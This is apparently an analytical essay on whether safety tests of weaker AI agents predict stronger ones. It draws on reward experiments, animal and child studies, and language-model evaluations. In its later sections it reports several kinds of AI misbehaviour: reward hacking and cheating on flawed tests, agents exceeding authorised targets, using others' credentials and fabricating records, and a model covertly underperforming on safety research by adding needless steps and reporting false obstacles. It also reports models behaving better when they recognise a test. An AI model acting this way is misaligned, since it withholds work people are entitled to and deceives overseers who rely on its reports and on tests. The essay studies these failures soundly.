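A change in the environment, such as longer tasks, can cancel out an improvement that comes with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) compares finished coding agents, without a training sweep, and measures how far their visible test scores overstate the quality of the programs they write. The gap was smaller for more capable models but larger for longer programs, reaching 100 percentage points on some tasks of more than 25,000 lines. Developers give their most capable agents the longest tasks, so overstated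 scores may be as common in practice as they were with weaker agents.

### Needs and sympathy in small agents

None of these rewards is much like hunger or sympathy. A few experiments have used such drives, but the agents were far simpler than an insect.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gave small agents three needs that build up over time: to explore, to grasp things and to open doors. If the needs are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the total drive is $D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$, and the reward for relieving them at each step is the amount by which $D$ falls. Each need starts at 0.5, so $D$ starts at 0.75. These rewards add up over an episode to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can never collect more than 0.75 from satisfying its needs. It can earn up to about 1 more by finishing its task, which is to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

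Metoyer then added an action that resets all the needs to zero, a kind of painkiller. The best policy is to take it once or twice and still finish the task, which earns at least 1.46 on every layout checked. The agents didn't learn this policy. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the painkiller, but in only 2 of 80 with it. With the painkiller available, they mostly wandered about with their needs satisfied, earning about 0.7. When each dose subtracted 0.1 points, they learned the task in all 20 runs.

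The proposal to test early assumes that bad behavior in a weak agent is informative about the reward function. Here the reward favored the right behavior, but the agents were too poor at learning to find it. A stronger learner might do well with the same reward function. Developers who discard every reward that fails in a weak agent may therefore throw away good ones. To find out, they would have to work out the best policy, as Metoyer did, which is feasible in a small grid but not in the real world.

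Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied something closer to sympathy. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a hungry partner. The researchers compared an agent that only sees the partner's hunger with one that also suffers from it. The second agent's drive is

$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$

In the simplest version, each agent is either well fed or hungry, and going hungry raises its drive by 2.94. A well-fed agent that passes its food has a 10% chance of going hungry itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. With a weight of 0.5 on the partner's drive, relieving the partner's hunger is worth $0.5 \times 2.94 = 1.47$, so passing the food increases the agent's expected reward. For an agent that looks one step ahead, this holds at any weight above 0.1. At a weight of zero, passing never increases its reward,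 however clearly it can see that its partner is starving.

The agents shared food reliably only when the partner's distress entered their reward. With that reward, an agent that couldn't see the partner's state passed food indiscriminately, while one that could see it passed food more often when the partner was hungry. This comparison improves the agent's information and keeps the reward the same, so it is a capability sweep with two levels.

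The researchers also tried a version where the agent had to infer hunger from its partner's expression, using a predictor it had trained on its own expressions. This resembles Byrnes's idea that sympathy works through something learned. In a slightly larger world, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps with a trained predictor and about 1,200 with one left random. Without sympathy in the reward, they lasted about 340 steps. The same reward code therefore worked much better with a good predictor than with a bad one, as one would expect from the waiter's $q$.

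Other toy experiments also indicate that caring has to be built in. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) attributes cooperation mainly to how heavily an agent weights its partner's welfare, rather than to how well it learns to predict the partner. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes agents that use their own experience to imagine how their actions will affect others.

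Nobody has published a capability sweep under human-like social drives. Yoshida and Man used networks of 16, 32 and 64 units, but with a different environment for each size, so their results can't separate the effect of network size from that of the environment. Their agents also couldn't look away, hide the partner's face or make it smile. Researchers could fairly easily test capability and avoidance together by keeping the sympathetic reward fixed, adding an action that covers the partner's face, and training networks from 16 units up to many thousands. If small agents share food and large ones cover the face, that would be the first direct evidence on how a social drive holds up as capability grows. Covering a face is still much simpler than what a person does when he avoids sympathy for a beggar by telling himself that the beggar is probably fine.

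### When the curve can be trusted

The best recent success at predicting large models from small ones is SimHack, a simulator by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026). They gave coding models tasks with known loopholes, such as letting the model write the function that tests its own program, and tried to predict the training step at which at least half of a model's answers would exploit the loophole. For each task, SimHack tracks only the probability that the model gives a correct answer, a hack or something else, not the model's billions of parameters. It uses past runs to estimate how rewarding one kind of answer changes the odds of the others.

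The researchers fitted the SimHack simulation to 10 training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs of a model with 4 billion. Repeated runs of the same training plan produce habitual hackers at different steps, so they predicted the median step for each plan. On eight plans SimHack hadn't seen, the predicted median was off by 11.3%. Predicting further runs from five real runs of each plan gave an error of 23.5%. Predicting from how much a model hacked before training would have failed, because models that hacked more at that stage did not always become habitual hackers sooner.

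Several things made this possible. The small model already used the loopholes, so there was something to measure, and a detector could recognize the hacks. Both models worked on the same tasks, and the larger one was only about seven times the size of the smaller. The researchers could also sample the larger model's answers before its reinforcement learning began. Doing the same with a brain-like AGI would reveal very little, because it starts out knowing almost nothing.

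Without such advantages, fitted curves do worse. For example, Yao and colleagues measured a hacking rate of 18.3% at 32 billion parameters. A steady percentage decline fitted to the three smaller models would have predicted about 9%, and a straight line would have predicted less than zero.

Understanding the reward doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. Some of Metoyer's agents learned to repeatedly drop a key and pick it up again, because grasping relieved a need. Metoyer had derived a formula for how tempting this should be. It predicted that at most 2 of 10 agents would do it if they cared less about the future, but 7 of 10 did. Of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer fixed in advance, 9 failed, which is a useful indication of how often a careful researcher is wrong about very simple agents.

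Phase transitions are the hardest case because the behavior doesn't change before the threshold. A curve fitted to how often the first three waiters lied would wrongly predict an honest fourth, but one fitted to the expected reward for a lie can do better. If the waiters are evenly spaced in capability, a line through the second and third values, −2 and −0.5, correctly gives +1 for the fourth. Testers therefore have a much better chance of predicting the transition if they measure what a bad action would earn instead of waiting for an agent to choose it. In the traffic simulator, they could have parked the car on the ramp by hand and watched the proxy reward go up, without training a capable agent.

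Looking inside the agent may also give early warning of cheating. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on flawed tests. The share of those tests it passed rose to 86%, while its score on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. Before it began cheating regularly, the model got better at judging whether its programs were correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about the difference. When a checkpoint scored high on these abilities but rarely cheated, the model went on to cheat a lot later in training. The warning came from earlier stages of the same model, so it isn't yet evidence that tests on a small model can warn of cheating in a large one.

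Testers can measure the reward for a bad action only if somebody has thought of that action. Parking the car is obvious once a large network has done it, but the designers of a superhuman agent would need to list its best strategies before it existed. A sweep can show whether known bad actions are becoming more or less attractive, and how quickly. The fitted curve contains no information about an option that only the stronger agent has and that no tester imagined.

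## Animals and people with similar drives and different abilities

Animals and people are the only agents we can observe that combine innate drives with brain-based learning, and they span a rough range of capabilities. In Byrnes's theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem compute the reward, and mammals share much of this machinery. The cortex and other learning parts are vastly larger in people than in mice. If the reward were really the same, we could treat the mouse as the weak agent in the sandbox and the person as the strong one, then ask whether someone who had studied only mice would have predicted what people do.

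### How much of the reward is shared

*A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) maps 433,369 human cells and compares the neurons with those in an earlier mouse atlas. Most types of neuron had a counterpart in the other species. For example, people and mice both have a pathway that senses body fat and controls appetite. Genetic damage to this pathway causes severe obesity in both, as it does in many other vertebrates.

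Of the 413 human neuron clusters, 131 had no match in the mouse. This is partly because the human and mouse atlases cover somewhat different areas, but even in one region that both sampled well, 30 of 91 human clusters had no counterpart. Parts that the two species share can also differ in detail. One group of human appetite neurons carries both the receptor for leptin, a hormone that signals body fat, and the receptor that the obesity drug semaglutide acts on. In mice, separate groups of neurons carry these receptors. Comparing mice with humans is therefore like testing agents of increasing capability while also changing their reward code, mostly in places that nobody understands yet.

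### Rats that free a cagemate

Helping is more relevant than hunger to the designers of a kind AGI. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025) shut one rat of each pair in a clear plastic box and left its cagemate free outside. The free rat could open the door, but nobody taught it how. Over 12 daily sessions, 14 of the 32 free rats learned to open the door and did so about 10 times each. The other 18 almost never opened it.

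The helpers had spent more time interacting with their cagemates before the test began. They also had 2.6 times as much activity in the gene for the oxytocin receptor in a brain area involved in reward. The researchers measured this after the test, so helping could have caused the difference rather than the other way around. Suppressing oxytocin neurons in another group of rats did not significantly reduce helping.

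Only 4 of the 32 free rats opened the door on the first day, so at least 10 of the 14 eventual helpers would have failed a one-day test. Lack of skill can hide good motives as well as bad ones. Hazani and colleagues say they can't be certain whether the other 18 rats lacked the motivation or the ability to learn the task.

It isn't clear what the helper rats wanted either. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that have repeatedly freed a companion keep opening the box even when it is empty. Perhaps they have formed a habit, or they like opening the door.

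Someone who had studied only rats could have predicted that people tend to favor their own group, because rats free trapped cagemates but not trapped strangers of an unfamiliar strain. But they probably could not have predicted that some people send money to strangers on other continents or give up meat for the sake of animals.

### Old drives and new means

A genome can't describe everything an animal should want, so innate drives have to respond to fairly simple signals. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes mentions evidence that the human brainstem has an innate face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A mouse's detector for approaching birds responds to any dark blob that expands overhead. These signals become less reliable when something else starts to produce them.

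In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues studied the need for company in mice, which builds up in isolation and makes them more sociable when they are reunited. Harvard MCB, the university's molecular and cellular biology department, describes two of their experiments. In one, mice that could see, hear and smell their cagemates through a divider still became just as lonely, because they needed touch. In the other, isolated mice were offered tunnels of bare plastic or fuzzy cloth. They overwhelmingly preferred the cloth and sought less company after spending time in it, so the fabric had partly satisfied a drive that normally leads mice to other mice.

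Refined sugar had a similar effect on people, on a much larger scale. A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit and honey, which also contain other things or are hard to get in large amounts. People later learned to extract the sugar and add it to almost anything.

Tests on less able agents could have predicted part of this. Rats and small children eagerly drink sugar water, so a tester who thought to offer it would have discovered that the drive rewards sweetness rather than nutrition. But watching them would not have suggested that people would clear whole islands to plant sugar cane, invent sweeteners with almost no calories, or turn down dessert to protect their teeth. The people who do these things have much the same innate taste for sugar as rats and small children, but differ in what they know and what else they want.

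Contraception separates the sex drive from reproduction, the result that made it useful. For most of history, sex led to children often enough that evolution could spread genes for wanting sex without also giving animals a desire for descendants. Watching animals mate couldn't have shown which desire they had, since both would produce the same behavior. An experiment could have, because a male rat continues to mate after a vasectomy. That result would have warned Ev, the imaginary designer who wanted her creations to leave many descendants, that they might want sex without wanting descendants.

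Even so, Ev could not have learned from the rat what people would do with contraception. Unlike the rat, people know that sex can lead to offspring, so they understand what contraception prevents. Many use it to have two children instead of eight, then devote enormous effort to those two. Others go through years of fertility treatment to have one. To predict this, Ev would have needed to know what people come to value over a lifetime, as well as which signals their drives respond to.

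Testers can still borrow a method from these cases by giving a weak agent something that only a stronger agent could have made, such as sugar water or a cloth tunnel, and seeing whether its drives make it prefer the substitute to the real thing. This is much like parking the car on the ramp by hand in the traffic simulator.

### Children who learn to lie

Comparing people with each other avoids some of the problems of comparing species, because people's drives are more alike. The best test is to raise an ability deliberately without changing the reward. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues did this with three-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015).

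The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game, which is close to the waiter's choice about the fish. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by lying. A child who collected ten candies won a favorite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds.

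Some of the children then had half a dozen training sessions, where they learned that people can believe different things. For example, a child who had found no pencils in a pencil box learned that someone else would still expect pencils. The other children were trained on an unrelated subject. Afterward, the children who had learned about beliefs were more likely to lie for the candy, and the difference lasted over a month. The prize was just as attractive before the training, but these children had not known how to get it.

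All 42 children had a perfect record of honesty, but that record was a very poor predictor of their later honesty. Someone who understood why they were honest could have made a better prediction, because a child who doesn't realize that other people can hold false beliefs has no reason to try to create one.

Children can also use the same ability to be kind. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, worked with 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had not told a polite lie when they received a disappointing present. After four lessons about characters' thoughts and feelings, children were more likely to tell one than children who had read stories about physical events. The effect had faded six months later. Understanding other minds made both kinds of lie easier, and the children's motives determined which one they told.

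### When cleverer players cooperate more

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested whether intelligence makes people more cooperative. Across their experiments, 792 people played games for money. In the main game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. The game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted four rounds on average.

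Suppose some players cooperate until their partner defects and then always defect, while others defect from the start. A player can then expect these totals:

| Player's strategy | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

If a share $x$ of partners are willing to cooperate, cooperating is the better strategy when

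$192x + 87(1-x) > 125x + 100(1-x)$

which means when $x$ is above about 16%. If the game has only a 50% chance of continuing, it lasts two rounds on average and the threshold rises to 38%.

The researchers divided students into groups with higher and lower scores on an intelligence test, without telling them how they had been divided. The groups cooperated about equally in the first few games. The higher-scoring group's cooperation rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the lower-scoring group's stayed at about 40%. When the researchers asked whether players cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

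The lower-scoring players more often defected just after both sides had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them far more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to knowing a rule but failing to apply it. In games without this temptation, they found no significant difference in how well the groups coordinated. In the shorter version of the prisoner's dilemma, both groups generally cooperated little, apart from one unusual session of high scorers. Intelligence seems to have helped players earn the rewards the game offered, without making them generous.

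Extrapolating from the lower-scoring group would have given the wrong prediction for the higher-scoring group, because the lower-scoring group's rate of cooperation was low and showed no sign of rising. Someone who calculated the payoffs would have had a better chance of predicting correctly. Personality did little to predict long-run cooperation. Groups of more agreeable people cooperated about 10% more at first, but most of the difference disappeared as they played.

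These players also had roughly equal power, and anyone who betrayed a partner could expect retaliation. If the partner couldn't retaliate and had to keep cooperating, defecting every time would earn 200 points over four rounds, compared with 192 for cooperating. An agent much more powerful than its partners might often be in this position.

Knowing that a partner is less able can make people less cooperative. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In another game, where players did best by coordinating but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. A superhuman AGI would presumably also know that its partners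 were less able.

### Are intelligent people nicer?

Games among students last less than an hour, so studies of lasting traits are also useful. Psychologists often study the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which all involve disregard for others and a tendency to manipulate them. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between these traits and mental ability. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reached much the same conclusion from 143 studies. Both results count against the idea that clever people tend to be more callous or manipulative, without suggesting that they tend to be less so.

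*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) found a weak negative relation between intelligence and psychopathy. Among 27,094 people, the correlation was −0.07. For antisocial personality disorder, which involves persistent disregard for rules and other people, it was −0.13. At a correlation of −0.07, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence would be expected to score only 0.14 standard deviations below average in psychopathy, which is too small a difference to notice in one person.

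The correlation for antisocial disorder may also partly reflect who gets caught. Doctors diagnose the disorder from a history of bad behavior, and clever people may be better at hiding theirs.

Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and good motives. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and by all appearances a good person, with William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor and whom Byrnes detests. He would be very hesitant to extrapolate even a solid relationship among people far beyond the human range. His hesitation seems right. Extending the psychopathy line to an agent 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence would put it 1.4 standard deviations below average in psychopathy, but nobody has data showing that the line continues that far.

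### What else differs

Species differ in both their drives and their abilities. Byrnes mentions that people occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth in a loving family, and that this often ends in serious injuries. A chimpanzee is less able than a person, but it also wants somewhat different things, so its behavior doesn't show what a person would do.

Comparisons between people involve more similar drives, but a very narrow range of ability. The players in the cooperation experiments were students at one university, so even the lower-scoring groups were probably fairly able. Cleverer people also tend to differ from others in education, income and health, any of which might affect how they treat people.

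Culture and law restrain everyone in these studies. If a talented accountant steals, colleagues might notice, and the accountant could lose their career and be locked up by the police. Good behavior under those conditions is weak evidence about an agent that can copy itself and doesn't need anyone's approval to survive. Absolute rulers are a little closer to that position, but they still depend on soldiers, cooks and doctors. They are also a poor sample of humanity, because people who badly want power are more likely to get it.

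### Two arguments from human nature

Byrnes describes two ways to argue that an AGI programmed with human-like social drives, such as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, would turn out well. The easy argument is that the AGI falls inside the human distribution in every respect, so whatever we observe in people will also hold for it. If people with normal drives and decent lives usually become decent adults, the AGI should too, and nobody needs to understand exactly why.

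This argument is very demanding because it requires an AGI to fall inside the human range "in every respect". If an AGI had 100 independent traits and each had a 99% chance of falling inside that range, the chance that all of them did would be only about 37%. Byrnes thinks an AGI would almost certainly fall outside the range on some trait, because it probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, and its programmers probably wouldn't copy the social drives perfectly. He thinks a more realistic hope is to understand perhaps 20% of the circuitry, responsible for 80% of people's social intuitions and behavior.

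Programmers may also deliberately give an AGI drives outside the human range. Byrnes thinks that separate circuits produce compassion for friends and pleasure in an enemy's suffering, so it may be possible to strengthen one and turn off the other. He expects side effects and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. No person has ever had twice the normal compassion and no spite, so we can't learn from observing people how an AGI with those drives would behave.

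The easy argument fails for a superhuman agent because its ability is by definition outside the human range. The agent might have 10 times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human skull, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether greater intelligence would systematically change its motives.

That leaves the hard argument, which requires a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to form people's values. With such a theory, programmers could work out which features of human drives and upbringing matter and predict the effect of changing one. Byrnes compares the theory to a whole textbook that nobody has written yet.

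Weak agents could help researchers develop a theory of how drives and experience shape what an agent comes to want. For ethical and practical reasons, researchers can't raise thousands of children with one social drive removed, or give the same child ten different lives. They could do both with small artificial agents, if those agents were simple enough not to suffer, and check whether the theory predicted what each one came to want.

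## Comparison with testing models trained on human text

Language models already match or beat people at many kinds of demanding work, and their developers routinely test them for bad behavior, so there is some experience of how well tests on one system predict the behavior of a more capable one. But some of that experience may not apply to brain-like agents, which, unlike language models, would not learn much of their behavior from human writing.

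Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then rewards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model practices tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

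### Testing code and testing a finished model

In the sandbox proposal, each test agent is disposable. Testers raise it to learn about its reward function, which developers then install in a new, larger agent. Evaluators of a language model, by contrast, test a particular set of learned weights, because the developer will run copies of those same weights for the public.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes three ways to check a model for misbehavior. Staff give the model fixed sets of tasks designed to provoke known kinds of misbehavior, such as getting around an explicit denial of permission. They observe it during training and in real use. They also have other AI agents search for situations in which it misbehaves, adjusting each attempt based on the model's response to the last. These searches found models using other people's credentials, and fabricating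 records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

OpenAI can also replay real conversations, with identifying details removed, and ask several models to continue from the same point. If the conversation involved software tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses. It would be hard to replay situations this way with brain-like agents, because each one has its own memories and concepts. For example, if two agents worked as waiters, testers couldn't start one from the middle of the other's evening.

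| | Brain-like agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The code for the reward function and the learning method | The learned weights, until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| What the test observes | Agents that each developed their own motives under that code | The behavior of the model that people will use |
| Can testers repeat a trial exactly? | Yes, from a saved copy, but the deployed agent goes on changing | Yes, from the same text, if they also fix the random choice of words |
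| What may change beyond human level | The situations it meets, its concepts and what it can conceal | How much of its behavior still comes from human text, and how well it recognizes tests |

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects a good reward function for a brain-like AGI to look something like ordinary Python code. He thinks the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of such code. No one could describe the source of a language model's good behavior in so few lines.

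Successive language models also don't form a capability sweep. A new model may differ from the old one in its training text, practice tasks and graders as well as in its ability. If it behaves worse, any of these could be the reason.

### Resetting the experiment

In a 2023 essay arguing that AI is easy to control, Pope and Nora Belrose pointed out that developers can experiment on an AI in ways that psychologists can't experiment on people. They can place it in many simulated environments, alter its internal processing, and see how its behavior changes. They can also repeat an experiment exactly, and reset the AI's memory after each trial so that it can't adapt to them.

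This would help a lot with the waiter who might lie about the fish. Testers could ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only how likely the manager seemed to find out, and it would have no memory of the earlier trials. They could then find the point at which that particular waiter starts to lie.

Byrnes replied that a brain-like AGI would learn all the time, unlike a language model with fixed weights, which would take in a newspaper only as a prompt. Reading the morning newspaper would change the AGI's weights, so the earlier experiments would be invalid or at least open to question.

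A commenter thought this was too strong. If experimenters had watched someone for a year, read their thoughts and reset their memory between trials, they would still understand that person fairly well after the person read the next newspaper. The commenter had once been shaken to realize how much AGI could change the world, but still walked and brushed their teeth the same way afterward. Competent experimenters would also study which kinds of news cause big changes in a person.

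Byrnes agreed that a newspaper would probably be harmless, but said the argument from repeatable experiments no longer established its conclusion, even if the conclusion was true. He also thought years of change were a better comparison than one morning. If employers could instantly copy any adult, he thinks they would often choose a capable generalist who could learn the job over a ready-made expert, because so many jobs need unusual combinations of knowledge. One of his examples combines rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. With 1,000 specialties, there are about 166 million combinations of three, and nobody will test an agent in all of them.

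Pope and Belrose are right that testers can save and restore an AI, and this applies to a brain-like one too. Developers could copy the deployed waiter every month, run the usual tests on the copy, and see whether it had changed. That would answer part of Byrnes's objection. But the copy would remember months of work at a particular restaurant, and it might notice if the test didn't fit those memories.

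Checking the agent's work would also get harder. *Foom & Doom 2* describes an AI that has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. A weaker AI can't judge one of its decisions in isolation, because the decision depends on everything the stronger AI has learned in that time. The weaker AI would have to learn much of the same material, and Byrnes worries that its motives could shift in the process.

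### Good behavior learned from people

Byrnes distinguishes the two kinds of AI by why each does something clever. A language model of 2025 did so mainly because a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI would do so as part of a plan that appealed to it because of rewards it had received.

During pretraining, seeing that the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. Brains don't turn observations into actions so directly. People often copy one another, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. Someone with no social drives who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but doesn't start wanting to do what other people do. In the same way, a brain-like waiter could watch an honest colleague for years and learn only what a waiter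 gains by being honest.

He gives a partly made-up example to show how much of a language model's ability comes from pretraining. The model has to produce a difficult proof, and its chance of success rises at each stage. The increase can be measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterward | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | $10^{-50}$ | |
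| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RLHF and similar methods | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 95% of the bits of information. On this view, later training mostly selects among kinds of behavior the model has already learned from people.

A model trained on human text also learns its good behavior from that text. When people in ordinary text are kind, they are usually not waiting for a chance to betray someone, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either. Suppose, for illustration, that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behavior is kind and stays kind, 3% is kind but turns bad when an opportunity arises, and 37% is visibly bad. If RLHF removes everything visibly bad, the first two shares grow to about 95% and 5%. Their ratio stays at 20 to 1 because human raters can't tell the two kinds of behavior apart.

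RLVR rewards any route to success that the grader accepts. If each round of practice raised the odds of the treacherous kind by a factor of 1.2, its share would be 24% after 10 rounds and 66% after 20. If developers fixed enough faulty tasks to lower the factor to 1.05, its share after 20 rounds would be 12%. Byrnes expects that developers can reduce how much good behavior is lost as competence grows, but doesn't know whether they can eliminate the loss.

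The argument also implies that a model that does what people would do should be only roughly as capable as people. To get far beyond them, Byrnes says, it would need much more selection for success and much less influence from human text. If so, friendly behavior at human level is weak evidence about a superhuman model, since the human text that made the model friendly would have less influence. A brain-like AGI would lack that source of friendliness from the start, so its programmers would have to produce friendliness through the reward function.

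Developers might hope to get a reward the way language models do, by training a network on examples of good and bad behavior and using its scores. Byrnes thinks this would fail, because RLHF makes only gentle adjustments to a model that is already capable. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing the reward harder eventually makes the answers worse. The result is often harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behavior by strongly optimizing its reward, so it might exploit the same errors in the reward competently. A developer who has only seen language models break down into nonsense could easily underestimate that danger.

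### Beyond the ceiling

By late 2026 the ceiling clearly no longer held in mathematics. An internal, general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, AI also led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the proof came via Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

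A model may not have to stop imitating people to get superhuman results. Suppose an imitator has a 0.1% chance of proving some theorem on each independent attempt. With an automatic proof checker and 5,000 attempts, it has over a 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof, without any change to its weights. So superhuman results in a field with automatic checking don't by themselves show that the influence of human text has weakened.

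However, developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, and counting bits may understate its importance. Suppose pretraining raises a model's chance of proving an open theorem from $10^{-50}$ to $10^{-12}$, and reinforcement learning on easier problems then raises it to 10%. Pretraining accounts for 78% of the bits, but without reinforcement learning the model would in practice never produce the proof.

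Byrnes wrote that his rule of thumb might stop being true if RLVR grew enough, and that people should then worry more about deception. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily took the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture offline to build new safeguards, because it got around instructions and restrictions to finish its tasks. This fits Byrnes's warning, but it is only one model, and the incident doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause.

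Better evidence comes from an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, described in the Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026). The researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus readily cheated on graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model in situations unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

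In an earlier experiment with the opposite result, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. So bad behavior learned from a narrow task sometimes spreads to unrelated tasks and sometimes stays within tasks of the same type.

Hacker Opus is modestly encouraging because it shows that a flawed reward doesn't always corrupt everything a model does. But the good behavior that survived was there before the flawed reward, and a brain-like agent trained on the same tasks from birth would have no such earlier behavior. The experiment also shows how testing can miss a problem, since a tester who never mentioned grading would have found nothing wrong.

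### New failures in a new model

Developers often measure progress by giving a new model the tests that an older one failed. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the newer model did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's safety overview also rated Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

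Astra turned out to have a different fault, which OpenAI described in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that when they used Astra for safety research, it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

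The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (ITHome) describes the experiment that followed. The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Sol showed essentially no gap.

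The researchers then removed suspicious runs, to see what the rest had in common.

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs where Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs where its reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Astra's reasoning therefore rarely contained a decision to do less, though it often showed some unease. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. This seems plausible, since some of the tasks sounded unpleasant, such as training models to evade monitors. But OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

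The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training continued. One of the graders in that training scored covert withholding somewhat higher than either an open refusal or full completion, though OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the problem. If it did contribute, an ordinary flaw in a reward affected a model that also had a great deal of human text to learn from.

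Anyone who had tested only Sol would have had no reason to expect this. The failure was also rare enough in everyday use to be easily missed. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's figures for its employees' own work. Astra's reasoning showed it explicitly deciding to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. At the higher rate, a tester would need about 1,200 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and would still have to recognize it. OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag most of the sessions that had worried its staff.

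Old tests still have some use. The drop from 48% to 0% may well reflect a real improvement, and developers can now test later models for covert underperformance. OpenAI also found that models that did better on the tests tended to behave better in real use. Such tests can rank models on failures that someone has already noticed, but they are much less useful for predicting what the next model will do wrong.

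### Models that recognize tests

Language models are trained on text about AI evaluations, and they increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In October 2025 the journalist Victor Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well afterward. Earlier models might have done the same without mentioning it.

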